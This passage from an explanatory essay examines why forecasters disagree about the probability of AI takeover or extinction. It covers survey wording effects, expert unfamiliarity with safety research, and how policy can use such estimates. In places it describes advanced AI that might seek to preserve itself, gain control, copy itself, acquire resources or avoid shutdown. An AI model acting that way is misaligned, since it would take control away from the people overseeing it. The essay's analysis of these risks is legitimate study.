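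The two groups differ by a factor of more than 150 on catastrophe by 2100, but hardly at all on severe harm over a thousand years. Both expect very capable AI this century, but the sceptics think it will take centuries longer to displace humans. If the sceptics' 30 percent chance of severe harm were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percent would fall before 2100. They put the chance of catastrophe by then at only 0.12 percent, so they must expect most of the danger to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. A ten-year estimate therefore covers the part of the future on which such people disagree most. Even the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans is 2045, nine years after the ten-year period ends in 2036, although the group gave that date before the advances of the past three years.

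The dates reflect more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of a person's estimate reflects how fragile they think the world is, and has little to do with AI.

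The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the study disagreed because the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is serious because the point is close to the central disagreement about Kokotajlo's 70 percent, which is whether disaster or survival depends on several conditions being met.

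The tournament results give no evidence that forecasters who do well on short-term questions also judge existential risk better. That weakens another reader's claim that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to convince intelligent people with good forecasting records.

Both groups said that seeing their own peers change their minds would be highly informative. Learning from people one trusts is reasonable, but it means that if 20 AI safety researchers all say 30 percent, their estimates are not 20 independent measurements.

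People who are new to the subject change their estimates much more easily. At the Harvard event, Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 50. Organisers surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A public opinion poll on AI risk may therefore partly measure what people have recently heard.

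### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different wordings to random subsets of researchers, so differences between the groups' answers come from the wording or from chance. The expected date for human-level machines depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations, and also on the question's form. Some respondents estimated the chance that, within each of several fixed periods, machines would become able to do every task. Others estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues report that the chance reached 50 percent after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second group's.

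This matters for the first factor in a ten-year estimate. If one assumes for simplicity that the chance is the same every year, the two answers imply the following chances that such machines exist within ten years:

1 − 0.5^(10/34) ≈ 18%

1 − 0.5^(10/17) ≈ 33%

Everything else being equal, a takeover estimate based on the second would be almost twice as high as one based on the first.

The way a question is asked can have a far larger effect on very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, and their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. It then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

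The second answer is not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, with no particular number in mind. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

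Forecasters get little practice at telling small probabilities apart. One common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001, so both look nearly perfect. Even a long record helps little. If a hundred independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them happens, compared with 90 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance. A record of no events in a hundred is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower probability.

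Nobody knows how much this affects experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expects the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had already thought about the risks, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would still matter. By the time of his interview, Karger had not repeated the experiment with either group.

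This problem mostly affects low estimates. A panel median of 0.8 percent might reflect much the same view as LeCun's 0.01 percent, which did not match his own comparison of the risk with that of an asteroid strike. High estimates such as Jurkovic's 50 percent are less exposed, because people have plenty of experience with even odds, as in coin tosses.

Researchers can improve how they ask for estimates by practising on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. According to Rodriguez and Harris, early results from one such project suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Researchers don't yet know whether a method that works for lightning deaths also works for something that has never happened.

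### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Some worried researchers think that their colleagues disagree because they have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* by surveying 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts' answers formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control.

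Many of the experts knew little about AI safety research. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Experts who knew less tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the other experts.

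Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from unfamiliarity with this research than from rejecting its premises, but the survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

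Field also gave each participant a short text to read, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. A short text is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Lack of knowledge may explain why some AI researchers have never considered a takeover, but it does not explain why well-informed people still disagree.

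Only about one in ten people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents worked on AI safety, so the differences between professions are especially uncertain.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has a valid method for producing these probabilities, so governments should not base policy on them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident because there have been millions of accidents, and astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because the laws of motion are well tested. AI takeover has no past cases, and no tested theory predicts how an AI far more capable than people would behave. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which nobody has shown to be accurate for such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy results, published a year later, strengthen this objection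 because they removed one of the few ways to decide whose judgement to prefer.

The objection does not apply to every unique event. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored four forecasting tournaments with questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Karger says this work showed that in some areas ordinary people could forecast at least as accurately as experts. But there had been many elections before the Russian one, and its result was known within months.

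Carissa Véliz adds that people's wishes influence their predictions. She told The Irish Times that paying too much attention to frightening forecasts can be dangerous, because frightened people may become paralysed or give more power to those who do not deserve it in return for a promise of safety. She also thinks that people produce the future instead of merely predicting it. This is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as fate, and a conditional estimate allows for it by stating what people could do differently. But fear of a number is not evidence that it is wrong. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she seems to accept that the forecasts contain some information.

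### The probability hidden in a decision

Karger replies to such criticism that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. Politicians who debate new rules for AI assume that the danger is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. If they gave a number, others could argue that it was too high or too low.

Describing a probability only in words can cause serious misunderstandings. Jeffrey Friedman recounts how, in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

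A simple calculation shows how a decision can contain a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a government values preventing a takeover at $500 trillion, and a safety rule would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of takeover is above

$50 billion ÷ (10% × $500 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that accepts these values but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than 0.1 percent, even if it refuses to give an estimate.

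Governments can't avoid using probabilities, but that doesn't make the published ones accurate. Deciding whether to adopt a rule also requires estimates of the value of preventing a takeover and the effect of the rule, which are about as uncertain. A badly designed rule could even increase the risk, for instance if it stopped only the most careful developers.

### Uses that survive the criticism

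Karger recommends testing a policy with the estimates of people who disagree. If the policy makes sense at both 0.3 and 3 percent, nobody has to settle which group is right. The $50 billion rule passes this test. A rule with the same effect that cost $1 trillion would make sense only if the probability were above 2 percent, so the choice would depend on which group one believed. The estimates alone couldn't justify that rule.

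Comparisons between one group's answers are also more reliable than the answers themselves. If a person thinks the world is fragile, or tends to overestimate small probabilities, this affects their answers about both AI and nuclear war, so it partly cancels out when one compares the two. LEAP found that experts see several times as much danger in rapid AI progress as in slow progress, and for the same reason this comparison is more useful than either figure alone. Changes over time can be informative too, as long as researchers ask similar people the same question in the same words. Economists have surveyed expectations of inflation and growth this way since the 1960s, with the advantage that they can check the answers.

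These estimates are good evidence of what people believe. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, for example, puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. A regulator can ask what he has seen and what his company plans to do about it without knowing whether he is right. But nobody has the kind of evidence needed to treat his estimate as a known risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft part.

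Estimates can also show which evidence is worth collecting. In the 2023 study, both the concerned participants and the sceptics said they would worry more if an independent body found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A government that considers an expensive rule unjustified today could still pay for tests of these abilities and decide in advance what it would do if an AI passed them.
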